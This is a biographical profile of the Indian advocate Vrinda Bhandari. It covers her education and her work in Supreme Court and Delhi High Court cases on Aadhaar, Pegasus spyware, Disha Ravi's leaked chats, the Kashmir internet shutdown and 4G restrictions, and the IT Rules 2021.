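# Vrinda Bhandari: Indian advocate in privacy and digital rights law

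## Education, career and the courts where she practises

Vrinda Bhandari is an Indian advocate who practises in Delhi, often before the Supreme Court of India, and works on privacy, state surveillance and online speech. She studied law in Bangalore and then at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. Since 2023 she has been an Advocate-on-Record, which qualifies her to file cases in the Supreme Court on a party's behalf. Her work includes a challenge to Aadhaar, India's national identity number, and a case over Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator access to a phone. Vrinda Grover, another Delhi lawyer, has appeared in some of the same disputes, and readers of court reports can easily confuse the two.

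As a student, Bhandari was interested in why Indian courts take so long to decide cases. Her work on surveillance came later.

### The thirty oldest cases

Bhandari took her first degree, a five-year course, at the National Law School of India University (NLSIU) in Bangalore. She told the Rhodes Project, a series of interviews with women who had won the Rhodes Scholarship, that she had no lawyers in her family and knew hardly any. The interview, which The Interview Portal has reposted with a later introduction, is the fullest account of her early career.

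Her first internship was at the National Judicial Academy in Bhopal, which trains judges. Her task was to find out what had delayed the thirty oldest cases in a trial court. They were petty thefts and robberies that the court had not resolved after more than five years. Indian law at the time capped the prison term for simple theft at three years, so a person accused of it could wait longer for a verdict than the maximum sentence.

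Thirty cases picked for their age cannot show how long an ordinary case takes, because the sample leaves out every case that finished on time. The method is reasonable enough for finding the causes of delay, since they ought to be easiest to see in the oldest cases. Bhandari did not list the causes in the interview, but she came away asking whether a layperson could go to court and "expect an expeditious hearing, let alone a fair outcome".

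She spent much of the degree on that question, in electives, research projects and her own writing. In a final-year interview, Lawships' *Vrinda Bhandari* (2011), she gave part of the credit to her teachers at NLSIU, including Mrinal Satish. She also said that she had never been keen on mooting, the mock appeals where ambitious law students usually build a reputation, and had spent her time on research and sport.

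### Oxford

Bhandari won a 2012 Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for postgraduate study at Oxford. The selectors announced the award on 5 November 2011, according to Bar and Bench's *Conversation with NLSIUs Vrinda Bhandari winner of Rhodes scholarship*. She had a preliminary interview in Mumbai and a final one before a panel led by the industrialist Ratan Tata. The panels asked about case management, judicial activism and basketball, because the selectors consider leadership and sport as well as marks.

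She told Lawships that week that she planned to read for the Bachelor of Civil Law (BCL), which is a postgraduate degree at Oxford despite its name. She wanted to study civil procedure under Professor Zuckerman, along with criminal justice and human rights, and perhaps stay on for an MPhil. She then planned to return home and do research on delay.

Bhandari finished the BCL with distinction and won the Ralph Chiles prize in Comparative Human Rights. For her second degree, she chose the Master of Public Policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government instead of the MPhil. She also co-captained the university's women's basketball team.

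### What she meant by access to justice

Bhandari describes her early research most clearly in her Rhodes Project interview, which appears to date from between June and December 2013. She mentioned that the US Supreme Court had struck down the Defense of Marriage Act, which happened that June, and said that India was still waiting for its own Supreme Court to rule on the criminalisation of homosexuality, which it did that December.

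Bhandari examined the two parts of the phrase "access to justice" separately. She argued that people may be unable to reach a court at all because it is too far away or the case is too expensive, and that class and caste also keep people out. Access to appeals was uneven too. By her figures, nearly 10% of appealable decisions from Delhi, where the Supreme Court sits, were appealed to it, compared with as few as 1% from states such as Tamil Nadu, at the other end of the country. She concluded that the system favours litigants with money.

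Distance is an obvious possible explanation for such a large gap. A litigant from Chennai has to pay for travel and usually for a second set of lawyers in Delhi. But the two regions also produce different disputes, because Delhi is the seat of the central government and many national regulators, whose cases are more likely to reach the Supreme Court wherever it sits. The two percentages alone are not enough to separate the effect of the cost of distance from the effect of the kind of case.

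The other half of the phrase, justice, concerned what happens to people once they are in court: how long they wait, whether legal aid is any good, and whether different benches of the same court give the same answer to the same question. Bhandari was wary of reforms that pursue only speed. A court under pressure to cut its backlog can raise its disposal rate, the number of cases it closes, by giving each one less thought. This improves its statistics but leaves litigants no better off. In 2011 she had proposed consistency between decisions as a partial measure of quality. It is only partial because a court can be consistently wrong, but a researcher can count it.

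She was about to start a two-month consultancy for National Law University Delhi, on a study of court delay directed by the Supreme Court and the Law Commission of India, which advises the government on law reform. The researchers had to recommend immediate measures, such as new courts. They also had to produce a rational definition of "arrears", because counting late cases requires first deciding how long a case should take.

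### Practice in Delhi

Bhandari told interviewers in 2011 and 2013 that she would return to India. In the 2013 interview, she said it was easy to criticise the country, but she and her peers had benefited from its education system, and "if people like us don't go back then who will?"

She went back to practise as well as to do research. The introduction on The Interview Portal describes her as counsel who works almost exclusively in the Supreme Court, across a wide range of laws, and who independently drafted and filed a petition against the Aadhaar Act. An undated author note in The Caravan, a Delhi magazine, calls her a practising criminal lawyer and places her on the legal team of one petitioner in the challenge to criminal defamation. Another undated note, in The India Forum, identifies her as counsel for several individuals in the Pegasus litigation.

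Bhandari registered as an Advocate-on-Record on 18 May 2023, one of about 250 lawyers to do so that day, according to the Supreme Court of India's roll. Any advocate may be briefed to argue in the Supreme Court, but only an Advocate-on-Record can file a petition, document or notice of appearance there, as Deccan Chronicle's *No Advocates-on-Record Examination In 2026, Next Likely In 2027* explains.

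Qualifying as an Advocate-on-Record takes at least five years. Under the Supreme Court of India's notice for the 2025 examination, candidates needed a year of continuous training, which they could begin only four years after enrolling as advocates. Those who then pass a written test may apply to register. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) considered 205 such applications. It is not holding an examination in 2026 because of the number of Advocates-on-Record it already has.

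Before May 2023, Bhandari could draft a Supreme Court petition and help to argue it, but another lawyer had to lodge it unless the petitioners filed in person. "Filed", in the account of her Aadhaar petition, is therefore best read loosely. An Advocate-on-Record whose name is on a petition took formal responsibility for filing it, but may not have written the argument or presented it in court. Large constitutional cases are often argued by senior advocates, prominent barristers given that rank by the courts, who cannot file petitions themselves.

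Bhandari was still practising in 2026. The Supreme Court of India's *Miscellaneous Matters to be Listed on 15-07-2026* (2026) names her as counsel for the second, third and fourth respondents in a criminal transfer petition, a request to move a case from a court in one state to a court in another. Most of the list consists of transfer petitions, many of them apparently between spouses. Such work is a routine part of Supreme Court practice.

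### How a writ petition works

Most of the cases that made Bhandari known began as writ petitions, which are requests that the Supreme Court or a High Court enforce rights against the state. Article 32 of the Constitution lets a person go directly to the Supreme Court to enforce a fundamental right. Article 226 gives each High Court a broader power, since it can also act where the state has broken an ordinary law. Any enrolled advocate can file in the Delhi High Court, which gets many challenges to national policy because the central government sits within its territory.

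The petitioner sets out the facts in a sworn statement, names the right at stake and asks for a particular order, such as one striking down a rule. At a first hearing the judges either dismiss the petition or issue notice, which obliges the government to reply. The government answers with its own sworn statement, and the petitioner may respond. Meanwhile the judges can make interim orders, such as suspending the rule until they decide. They seldom hear witnesses, so writ petitions suit arguments about what a law means much better than arguments about what happened. A petitioner who suspects secret surveillance therefore starts at a disadvantage, because the government holds the evidence.

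A Supreme Court ruling binds every court in India, but the loser can only ask the same Court to reconsider. A petitioner who starts in a High Court can still appeal, though this adds years to the case. The Supreme Court also tells some petitioners to go to a High Court first. That may not be a hardship for someone in Chennai, given what Bhandari had found about the distance to Delhi.

### Aadhaar and the Puttaswamy judgment

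Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to residents and links to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. It is used to check identity remotely. For example, a shopkeeper who hands out subsidised grain sends a customer's number and fingerprint to UIDAI's central database, which confirms whether they match. Supporters wanted to stop people from drawing benefits under false names. Critics worried about a single database covering nearly the whole population, and about what happens to hungry people whose fingerprints fail to match.

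In 2012 K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, filed a writ petition against the Aadhaar scheme. The government's lawyers replied that the Constitution guaranteed no right to privacy. They could cite an eight-judge bench that had said so in 1954 and a six-judge bench that had said something similar in the early 1960s. Smaller benches had recognised the right many times since, but in the Indian Supreme Court a smaller bench cannot overrule a larger one, so the Court needed nine judges to settle the point.

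In August 2017, the Supreme Court unanimously held in Puttaswamy that privacy is a fundamental right under the Indian Constitution. The judges based the right on Article 21's guarantee of life and personal liberty and on related constitutional freedoms. They overruled two older decisions to the extent that those said otherwise.

The nine judges left the question of whether Aadhaar itself was lawful to a smaller bench, in a case with the same name. Lawyers often number the two cases to distinguish them, and *Shyam Divan*, Ashoka University's profile of a senior advocate who appeared in both, does the same.

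### Proportionality

A right to privacy that forbade every intrusion would be unworkable, since the police could never search a house. In 2017 the judges accepted that the state may limit the right, on two conditions. The state must act under a law, not just on an official's instruction. The limit must also pass the test of proportionality, which requires it to have a legitimate aim, serve that aim, be necessary, and do no more harm than good.

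In a made-up case, a city loses 200 library books a year to theft, and the council passes a valid by-law requiring every reader to give a fingerprint at the door.

1. **Legitimate aim.** Protecting public property is a proper purpose, so the by-law passes.
2. **Suitability.** The measure has to help. If fingerprints would cut the losses to 10 books a year, they help.
3. **Necessity.** The court asks whether something less intrusive would do the job. Suppose that a photo card would cut the losses to 20.
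4. **Balance.** Even if no alternative exists, the court weighs what the public gains, here 190 books, against what readers lose by handing over a fingerprint that they can never change.

Most of the argument in real cases is about the third step, where judges applying the same test to the same facts can reach different results. A judge who requires the alternative to work exactly as well as the measure under challenge will uphold the fingerprints, because ten more books are lost with cards, while one who requires it to work only about as well will strike the by-law down. The outcome also depends a good deal on who has to produce the figures. If the council must prove that cards would fail and has never tried them, it is likely to lose. Readers who must prove that cards would work face a different difficulty, because they have no library in which to test them.

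## Privacy and state surveillance: her court cases

Bhandari has worked on cases about three ways a state can intrude on privacy: making people hand over information, taking it in secret, and passing on what it already holds. The Aadhaar litigation concerned the compulsory collection of identity data, the Pegasus petitions concern the secret hacking of phones, and the climate activist Disha Ravi went to court over the disclosure of her private messages.

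Nobody denied that the state was collecting fingerprints for Aadhaar, so the judges in that case could begin with whether the collection was justified. The Pegasus petitioners and Ravi first had to establish what the state had done, because the government would not give a detailed answer about Pegasus and the police denied leaking anything about Ravi.

### Which Aadhaar petition was hers

Bhandari said on The Interview Portal that she drafted and filed a petition against the Aadhaar Act, but she did not name it. It was probably *Nachiket Udupa v Union of India*, from 2017, though this is an inference. When Justice Chandrachud gave an interim order in *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) and Anr Versus Union of India* that December, the court record listed her with the senior advocate K.V. Viswanathan. She is also the first of three assisting advocates listed in *Written Submissions on Behalf of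 Mr. K. V. Viswanathan*, dated 13 March 2018. The Advocate-on-Record in the group was T.V.S. Raghavendra Sreyas. The submissions cover Udupa's petition and one by the activist Aruna Roy, but only Udupa's fits Bhandari's description. Roy's dates from 2013, when Bhandari was at Oxford and the Aadhaar Act did not yet exist.

Udupa had needed an Aadhaar number to register his marriage, and his co-petitioner had needed one to register the renewed lease on his shop. They asked the Supreme Court to strike down the Aadhaar Act, along with a government direction that phone companies re-verify their customers through Aadhaar. If the Court upheld the Act, they wanted a way to opt out of it.

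### The argument over fraud

The government's main justification for Aadhaar was that it stopped people from stealing welfare. Viswanathan and his team replied that most of the theft was of a kind that a fingerprint could not stop. They divided fraud in the subsidised food system into three types:

- **Eligibility fraud:** a household that is not poor enough gets onto the list with false documents.
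- **Quantity fraud:** a shopkeeper makes a customer sign for 5 kg of grain and hands over 3 kg.
- **Identity fraud:** someone collects rations in the name of a person who is dead or invented, or holds two cards.

Checking a fingerprint helps only with identity fraud. It doesn't prevent quantity fraud, such as when a correctly identified customer gets 3 kg but is owed more. The lawyers said that no study had found identity fraud to be a large share of the losses, but that there was good evidence that quantity fraud was common.

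They also disputed the savings figures. The government claimed to have saved 140 billion rupees by deleting 23.3 million ration cards, but many of those deletions came before the cards were linked to Aadhaar. In Assam, officials had deleted 72,746 cards without linking any to Aadhaar. For cooking gas, UIDAI claimed savings of about 147 billion rupees in 2014–15, but minutes of a November 2015 meeting of senior officials put the annual saving from removing duplicates at less than one billion rupees.

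This mattered for proportionality because the lawyers argued that, once the petitioners had shown an intrusion on privacy, the government had to prove that nothing milder would work. They listed alternatives it had not examined, including smart cards, food coupons, text-message alerts and public audits of ration shops. Before Aadhaar, Chhattisgarh had cut the share of grain that went missing from 51% in 2004–05 to about 9% in 2011–12.

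Their other main objection was to compulsion. The police may take fingerprints from a suspect, but the Act required them from a whole population because some people might commit fraud. Although the government called enrolment voluntary, ministries had made Aadhaar a condition of 252 schemes by November 2017. The lawyers argued that the state cannot make people give up a right in exchange for a benefit they are already owed.

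The government and UIDAI answered that the system did not record why someone had authenticated, so it could not be used to build a picture of that person's life. They added that a fingerprint reveals nothing intimate. They also disputed the test, denying that the state had to choose the least intrusive method available, according to *Translating Aadhaar into constitutional claims*, an account in The Leaflet by a lawyer who had assisted another petitioner's counsel.

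### The 2018 judgment

The hearings took 38 days, and the judges dealt with 29 other petitions alongside Puttaswamy's, according to Ifri's *Questions of Fact* (2018). On 26 September 2018, four of the five judges upheld the Act. Justice Sikri wrote for himself and two colleagues, Justice Bhushan wrote a concurring opinion, and Justice Chandrachud dissented.

Applying the proportionality test, Justice Sikri found that getting benefits to the people entitled to them was a legitimate aim, and that a number tied to a fingerprint served it because a person could not easily enrol twice. On necessity, he used a moderate test, under which an alternative counts only if it achieves the aim in a real and substantial way. He found none, and wrote that the petitioners had been unable to suggest one even when the judges asked repeatedly.

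That is hard to reconcile with the list in the written submissions. The majority did not explain why each item on the list fell short. There may have been good reasons to reject them all. For example, a smart card can be lent or sold, and a public audit detects a theft only after it has happened.

At the balancing step, Justice Sikri weighed privacy against the claim of the poor to food and other necessities, which he treated as part of their dignity. He considered the amount of information people gave up to be minimal. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act* summarises the majority's view as that the Act gives disadvantaged people better access to what the state owes them. UIDAI claimed that its biometric matching was 99.76% accurate, and Justice Sikri reasoned that scrapping Aadhaar would harm far more people than it would help. But among a billion users, an error rate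 of 0.24% would affect 2.4 million people, and that rate doesn't include failures caused by a lack of phone signal at a ration shop.

The majority struck down the part of Section 57 that let private companies demand Aadhaar, and people no longer had to link it to phones and bank accounts, Scroll.in reported. The majority also struck down a power to disclose identity data on national security grounds, cut the time UIDAI could keep authentication records from five years to six months, and required parental consent to enrol children. Aadhaar stayed compulsory for state welfare schemes and income-tax numbers, according to Business Standard's *Rewind 2018* (2018).

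Viswanathan's team had argued for all of those cuts. Udupa lost his challenge to the Act as a whole but won several narrower points, including the one about phone companies. Other petitioners had made many of the same arguments, so the result cannot be credited to one legal team or to any one member of it.

Justice Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act, first because the government had introduced it as a money bill. Money bills are meant for taxation and public spending, and the upper house can only make recommendations on them. The majority accepted the classification because the Act's central provision dealt with benefits paid out of public funds. Justice Chandrachud thought the Act went well beyond spending, and Firstpost's *SC's Aadhaar verdict reiterates supremacy of Constitution* explains his objection that the procedure had taken away the upper house's power to amend the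 bill.

Justice Chandrachud also disagreed on proportionality, largely over the burden of proof. Justice Sikri had looked to the petitioners for a workable alternative. Justice Chandrachud held that the state had to show that less intrusive methods would fail, and that it had not done so. He also thought it wrong for someone's food to depend on whether a machine recognised their fingerprint.

In January 2021, the Supreme Court dismissed petitions to review the judgment, again by four to one with Justice Chandrachud dissenting. Parliament had amended the law in 2019 to let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with a customer's consent. The Court issued notice on a challenge to the amendment in November 2019, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Ordinance*.

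### Her clients in the Pegasus case

In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed customers of NSO Group had chosen as possible targets for Pegasus. More than 1,000 of the numbers were Indian. A note in The India Forum mentions that Bhandari had clients in the resulting litigation but does not name them.

Bhandari was one of seven lawyers who represented Rupesh Kumar Singh, a journalist and activist in the state of Jharkhand, and his wife Ipsa Shatakshi in the Supreme Court case over Pegasus spyware, according to Internet Freedom Foundation's *SC appoints a committee to examine the use of Pegasus spyware* (2021). The senior advocate Arvind Datar led the team. The foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, also helped with a petition by the journalists SNM Abdi and Prem Shankar Jha, but does not list Bhandari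 among the lawyers for that petition.

Singh reported on police violence against Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. He believed he was targeted because of his work on the killing of a porter whom the authorities had described as a Maoist. According to The Quint, the couple's petition and those from Abdi, Jha and a third journalist, Paranjoy Guha Thakurta, were the first from people personally affected. Earlier petitioners had sued in the public interest.

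The couple could not prove that anyone had hacked their phones. Singh and Shatakshi's *Writ Petition of Mandamus Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2021) states at one point that Pegasus had infected them, but elsewhere acknowledges that the extent of any hacking was unknown and that a number's presence on the list does not show even an attempt to infect the phone. Tests on other people's phones linked the list to Pegasus. Amnesty International examined 67 handsets whose numbers were on it and found 23 infected and 14 with signs of an attempt. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

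They sought to link the hacking to the Indian government by citing ministers' failure to deny using Pegasus and NSO Group's statement that it sells only to governments. This is reasonable grounds for an inquiry, but it does not rule out that a foreign government was responsible.

### Why they said hacking was not interception

Indian law already lets the government read people's messages. Section 69 of the Information Technology Act permits officials to order the interception, monitoring or decryption of information in a computer, and a committee of officials reviews each order. An older telegraph law covers phone calls. Ministers repeatedly cited these powers when members of Parliament asked about Pegasus.

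Singh and Shatakshi argued that Pegasus differs from interception, which gives an official access to a conversation that two people are having over the network. An operator can infect a phone with Pegasus through a missed WhatsApp call and then take control of the device. The operator can copy passwords and photographs, follow the phone's location, and switch on the camera and microphone, so an official can also hear people talking in the room when they are not using a phone.

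They said this made it a crime. Section 43 of the same Act prohibits entering a computer or introducing a virus without the owner's permission, and Section 66 punishes this with up to three years in prison. If Section 69 does not authorise the hacking, a minister's approval cannot make it lawful. There would also be no need to weigh security against privacy, because a law must authorise the state's action before proportionality is considered.

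The government could answer that Section 69 extends to information "stored" in a computer, which arguably covers copying old messages from a phone. The section is harder to apply to listening live through the phone's microphone or to planting the software.

The couple asked the Court to declare the use of spyware such as Pegasus illegal, require disclosure of any orders authorising its use on them, protect other citizens, and provide judicial oversight of complaints about hacking. They did not ask it to strike down Section 69, which the Internet Freedom Foundation was already challenging in a separate case. This meant they could win without the judges ruling on the whole interception system.

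### National security and the expert committee

In August 2021 the government filed what it called a limited affidavit. It denied all the allegations, called them unsubstantiated media reports and offered to appoint its own experts to investigate. The Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, told the judges that saying more would harm national security, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Pegasus Spyware Probe*. That month the defence ministry did tell Parliament, in an answer that covered only that ministry, that it had had no dealings with NSO Group, according to Newslaundry's *SC says nothing wrong with using Pegasus for security*.

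On 27 October 2021, the Court rejected the government's position and held that the state does not get "a free pass" whenever it mentions national security. Because the government had given no detailed reply, the judges accepted that the petitioners had shown enough to justify an investigation. They also turned down the offer of a government committee, because the government would have been investigating itself.

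Instead, they appointed a committee of three technical experts under a retired Supreme Court judge, R.V. Raveendran. The committee was to find out whether any Indian government had acquired Pegasus and used it on citizens, and to recommend changes to surveillance law. It could call for records from any authority. The Internet Freedom Foundation welcomed the order but worried about "death by Committee", a phrase used by Gautam Bhatia, who had assisted Viswanathan alongside Bhandari in the Aadhaar case. Earlier that year the Court had set up a committee on three disputed farm laws, and its report was still unpublished.

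The Pegasus committee reported in July 2022, and the judges read out parts of its findings that August. It had examined 29 phones and found malware on five. Reports differ slightly on what it concluded about Pegasus. In Bar and Bench's summary, the malware on the five phones was not Pegasus. ThePrint's *Supreme Court appointed technical committee couldn't find Pegasus spyware* reports that there was no conclusive proof of Pegasus and that the committee was unsure what the malware was. (The lawyer whom Bar and Bench quotes from the hearing is Vrinda Grover.)

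Amnesty International had reported finding Pegasus on the phones of five Indian journalists. Its findings and the committee's could both be right if the committee examined different phones, or if the traces had disappeared by the time it looked. Outsiders cannot check because the Court resealed the committee's report. The committee also said that the government had not assisted it. Without government records, it had little chance of establishing whether India had bought the spyware.

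### The 2025 hearing

The case returned to court on 29 April 2025, a week after a terrorist attack at Pahalgam in Kashmir. In the meantime, a US court had ruled against NSO Group in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp. Open's *The Return of Pegasus* reports that WhatsApp had identified 1,223 targets, including 100 in India, more than in any other country except Mexico.

Lawyers for several petitioners asked the judges to release the committee's report, with parts blacked out if necessary. Mehta objected. Justice Surya Kant, later Chief Justice, said the Court would not publish anything touching on national security, but people who feared their phones had been infected could ask and get a "yes or no answer", according to Supreme Court Observer's *Pegasus Spyware Probe*. He told the petitioners to supply names by the next hearing, according to Verdictum's *Manohar Lal Sharma v Union of India*. Pradhan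 reported in *'Nothing wrong in country using spyware'* that the judges would also consider how much of the report individuals could see.

A yes or no answer would help people whose phones were among the 29 the committee examined, though they would still not know who was responsible. It would not help anyone else.

Justice Kant also said there was nothing wrong with a country having spyware, and that the concern was whom it was used against. This was a remark in court, not a ruling, but it conflicts with Singh and Shatakshi's argument. If hacking falls outside Section 69, it is illegal whether the target is a journalist or a terrorist, until Parliament passes a law allowing it. The Court has never decided that point. It set the next hearing for 30 July 2025, and Supreme Court Observer's case page, last updated two weeks before that date, lists the case as pending.

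### Disha Ravi and the leaked messages

Delhi Police arrested Disha Ravi, a climate activist from Bangalore, in February 2021. They accused her of sedition over a "toolkit", an online document suggesting ways to support farmers protesting against the farm laws. News outlets then published what they presented as her private WhatsApp messages.

Ravi asked the Delhi High Court to stop the police from leaking investigation material and the media from publishing her private chats. Police may have good reason to read a suspect's messages, but that does not entitle them to give the messages to a television channel before trial. According to SFLC.in's *Sedition case against climate activist Disha Ravi*, the police denied leaking anything, and Ravi asked who was responsible if they were not. The judge had to consider her privacy and right to a fair trial, the needs of the investigation, and the freedom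 of the press.

In an interim order on 19 February 2021, Justice Prathiba Singh told media organisations to publish only verified material and not to broadcast leaks from the investigation. DT Next's *Toolkit Case* reports that she found signs of "sensationalism and prejudicial reporting" in some of the coverage. She directed the police to abide by their sworn statement that they had leaked nothing and did not intend to, but they could still hold press briefings within the existing rules.

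The judge did not order anyone to take down existing reports or the police's own tweets, and left that request for later. The order gave Ravi some protection against new leaks but did nothing about the messages people had already read. Holding the police to their sworn statement was still useful, because the judge did not have to decide who had leaked the messages, and anyone who later proved that the police had broken their word would also have proved that they had disobeyed a court order.

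Justice Prasad's order of 18 December 2023 in *Disha A. Ravi versus State (NCT of Delhi) & Ors* lists Bhandari and three other lawyers for Ravi. She was therefore on the team by then, but this does not establish that she argued for the interim order nearly three years earlier. The 2023 order is three sentences long and postpones the case until 20 March 2024, because it was already 3:40 pm and the case would probably take some time.

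## Internet access and online speech: her court cases

During a full internet shutdown, people in the affected area cannot post or read anything online. Throttling, which limits connection speed, leaves them connected but makes video calls and many websites unusable. Rules for online platforms restrict speech less directly, by giving companies such as Facebook a reason to remove posts even when no official has ordered it.

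Article 19 of the Constitution protects free speech but allows reasonable restrictions on grounds such as security and public order. As with privacy, a restriction must have a basis in law and be proportionate. A government that shuts down the internet has to explain why it could not block a few services or limit the shutdown to a few districts instead. If it slows the connection, it has to explain why a faster one would be unsafe. Disputes over platform rules often start with whether the ministry had the power to make them, because rules written under an Act of Parliament can go only as far as the Act allows. The ministry must then show that the rules do not push companies into deleting more speech than necessary.

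### The Kashmir blackout

On the evening of 4 August 2019, the Indian government cut off phones and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir, shortly before it ended the state's special constitutional status. *Between Security and Rights* (Gani, 2026) reports that the blackout affected 12.5 million people and that restrictions of some kind lasted 552 days.

Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the Kashmir Times, filed a writ petition six days later. Vrinda Grover was her advocate, according to Deccan Herald's reporting from the hearings. Bhandari worked for a different party. In *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, two Internet Freedom Foundation lawyers who acted in both Kashmir cases, thank Bhandari as a member of the legal team that worked on them.

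In Bhasin's case, that party was probably the Foundation for Media Professionals, a journalists' organisation. It and the Indian Journalists Union joined the case to support Bhasin, with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation. A press statement published by IFJ, the international federation of journalists' unions, does not list Bhandari among the union's lawyers, and she worked for the Foundation for Media Professionals in the later case. The link is still an inference, because Internet Freedom Foundation's *Foundation for Media Professionals approaches Supreme Court to support journalistic freedom* (2019) credits only Dushyant Dave and Astha Sharma with representing the group when it joined.

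Grover argued that the state may restrict speech but not extinguish it. She told the judges that the orders concerned slower 3G and 4G data, but people had no internet at all. She also asked why the authorities had cut off landlines if they were worried about the internet. The judges pointed out that home wi-fi can run over a landline.

Lawyers for the two journalists' groups made broader arguments. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Journalistic bodies oppose communication and movement restrictions in Kashmir* reports that Huzefa Ahmadi, for the union, asked whether the government had chosen the least restrictive measure available. Dave argued that internet access is itself a fundamental right because people need it for essential services.

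The petitioners had trouble challenging the orders because the government would not produce most of them. It first cited national security, later cited the difficulty of collecting them all, and eventually gave the Court eight sample orders. The petitioners objected that a police inspector general had issued some of these without legal authority.

### The January 2020 ruling

On 10 January 2020, almost 160 days after the blackout began, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects speech and trade over the internet and that restrictions on access must be proportionate. Suspension orders could not be indefinite. The government had to publish them, and a review committee of officials had to reconsider them every seven working days.

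The judges did not decide whether the blackout was lawful or whether internet access is a right in itself. They told the government to review its own orders against the standard they had set. They also warned against relying too heavily on proportionality in national security cases, but did not say what test should replace it. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, who were counsel on the losing side of that point, argue that this weakens the ruling because the government can cite national security for almost any shutdown.

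They also criticise the Court for not answering the narrow question about the police inspector general. The judges could have decided it by reading the rules on who may suspend telecom services, without assessing any threat or defining any new right.

The duty to publish orders still helped the petitioners. In 2019 they had to challenge orders they had mostly not seen, but by spring 2020 they could put specific orders before the judges and show what was missing from them.

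### The fight over 4G

Four days after the judgment, officials restored slow mobile internet in parts of the region, but only for approved websites. The approved list grew from 329 sites at the end of January to 1,674 by 24 February. On 4 March, officials allowed access to all websites but kept mobile connections at 2G speed. Fixed lines were faster, but the region had about 73 mobile internet subscribers for every fixed-line subscriber.

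The speed limit mattered more when the pandemic closed schools and kept people away from hospitals. Internet Freedom Foundation's *SC issues notice in petition seeking restoration of 4G internet* (2020) gives the maximum speed of a 2G connection as 384 kilobits per second, compared with 150 to 300 megabits for 4G. At those speeds, a 100-megabyte recording of a lesson takes about 35 minutes to download on 2G and about five seconds on 4G.

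On 31 March 2020, the Foundation for Media Professionals filed a petition for the return of 4G. The Internet Freedom Foundation names Bhandari in its legal team, with Ahmadi as senior advocate and Shadan Farasat as Advocate-on-Record. The petitioners challenged how the government had used its power to suspend telecom services, not the power itself. They argued that throttling kept patients from seeing doctors by video, pupils from attending online classes and people from earning a living. They supported this with a technical expert's affidavit and testimony that a journalist had collected from doctors, teachers and others.

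They also suggested that the government could restrict only the districts where it expected trouble, or try faster internet in some areas first. These milder alternatives addressed the necessity step of proportionality and gave the judges options short of restoring 4G everywhere.

The Jammu and Kashmir administration replied that internet access is not a fundamental right, according to Firstpost's *Jammu and Kashmir opposes restoration of 4G services in Supreme Court*. Government lawyers told the judges that people could download health advice over 2G and that television and radio were carrying lessons. The Attorney General argued that security should take priority over individual rights. The Solicitor General cited 108 terrorist incidents between 5 August 2019 and 25 April 2020, a figure the petitioners did not dispute.

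All 108 incidents happened while the internet was cut off or restricted. They are good evidence of a serious threat, but they cannot show whether slow internet reduced it. The trial the petitioners proposed might have helped answer that by letting officials compare places with different speeds.

The Supreme Court of India decided *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* on 11 May 2020. The judges noted that the orders restricting internet access covered the entire territory and gave no reasons why every district needed them. They had held in January that a restriction must extend no further than necessary. But they said that cross-border terrorism could not be ignored, and they neither struck down the orders nor upheld them as proportionate.

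Instead, the judges sent the dispute to a special committee made up of the central government's home and communications secretaries and the chief secretary of Jammu and Kashmir, with the Home Secretary as chair. They thought the existing review committee, which had only state-level officials, might be unable to deal with a national security question. The new committee had to consider the petitioners' alternatives and "immediately determine" whether the restrictions were still necessary. The judges set no deadline and closed the case.

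### Whether a committee was a remedy

In its *Statement on Supreme Court's J&K 4G Decision*, the Internet Freedom Foundation was fairly hopeful, calling the order an incremental step and expecting 4G to return in phases. Its lawyers later became much more critical.

Mukhopadhyay and Gupta object that the committee consisted entirely of officials from the governments whose restrictions it was reviewing. They argue that the petitioners, who had gone to the Supreme Court under Article 32, never got a judge's ruling on whether the state had violated their rights. Adding central officials did little to make the committee independent, because the central government already controlled policing in the territory.

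Courts have reasonable grounds to defer to officials on security, because officials have intelligence that judges lack and a mistake could be fatal. In response, Mukhopadhyay and Gupta cite an Israeli Supreme Court decision on the route of a separation fence. That court accepted that military commanders know best where a fence helps security, but held that judges must decide whether it does disproportionate harm to the people living nearby. The Indian judges could likewise have accepted the government's account of the threat and still ruled on whether the threat justified slowing mobile internet for everyone in the territory.

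The Foundation for Media Professionals returned to court in June 2020 with a contempt petition, complaining that nobody outside government knew whether the committee existed. In July the Attorney General told the judges that it had met twice and put off a decision on 4G for two months. He offered to show them the minutes, but only in a sealed cover. According to *J&K 4G ban* (Srivastava, 2020), the home ministry confirmed in an affidavit that the committee had decided against restoring 4G for the time being.

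Full-speed internet returned on 5 February 2021, almost nine months after the May order. Shutdowns remain common in India. Gani cites a count of 65 shutdowns in 2025, second only to Myanmar's 95.

### The challenge to the IT Rules 2021

The petitions against the IT Rules 2021 concern online speech. Under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. The rules set conditions for keeping this protection, known as safe harbour.

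Bhandari and Apar Gupta represent two of the petitioners in *Foundation for Independent Journalism v. Union of India* in the Delhi High Court. According to a November 2024 order in the case, their clients are Live Law Media, which publishes the legal news site LiveLaw, and T.M. Krishna, a South Indian classical singer and writer.

The litigation covers Parts II and III of the rules. Part II governs platforms and messaging services. It requires large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message. This is hard to do without weakening end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Part III governs online news and streaming. Complaints about a news site can go from the publisher to an industry body and then to a government committee. The petitioners are concerned that this gives officials too much influence over the press, according to SFLC.in's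 *Constitutional Challenges to the Information Technology*.

Part III applies directly to LiveLaw as a news publisher. Krishna, an artist whose audience shares his work on social media, has an obvious interest in Part II. The court's orders do not separate the challenges by petitioner, so each client's case may cover both parts.

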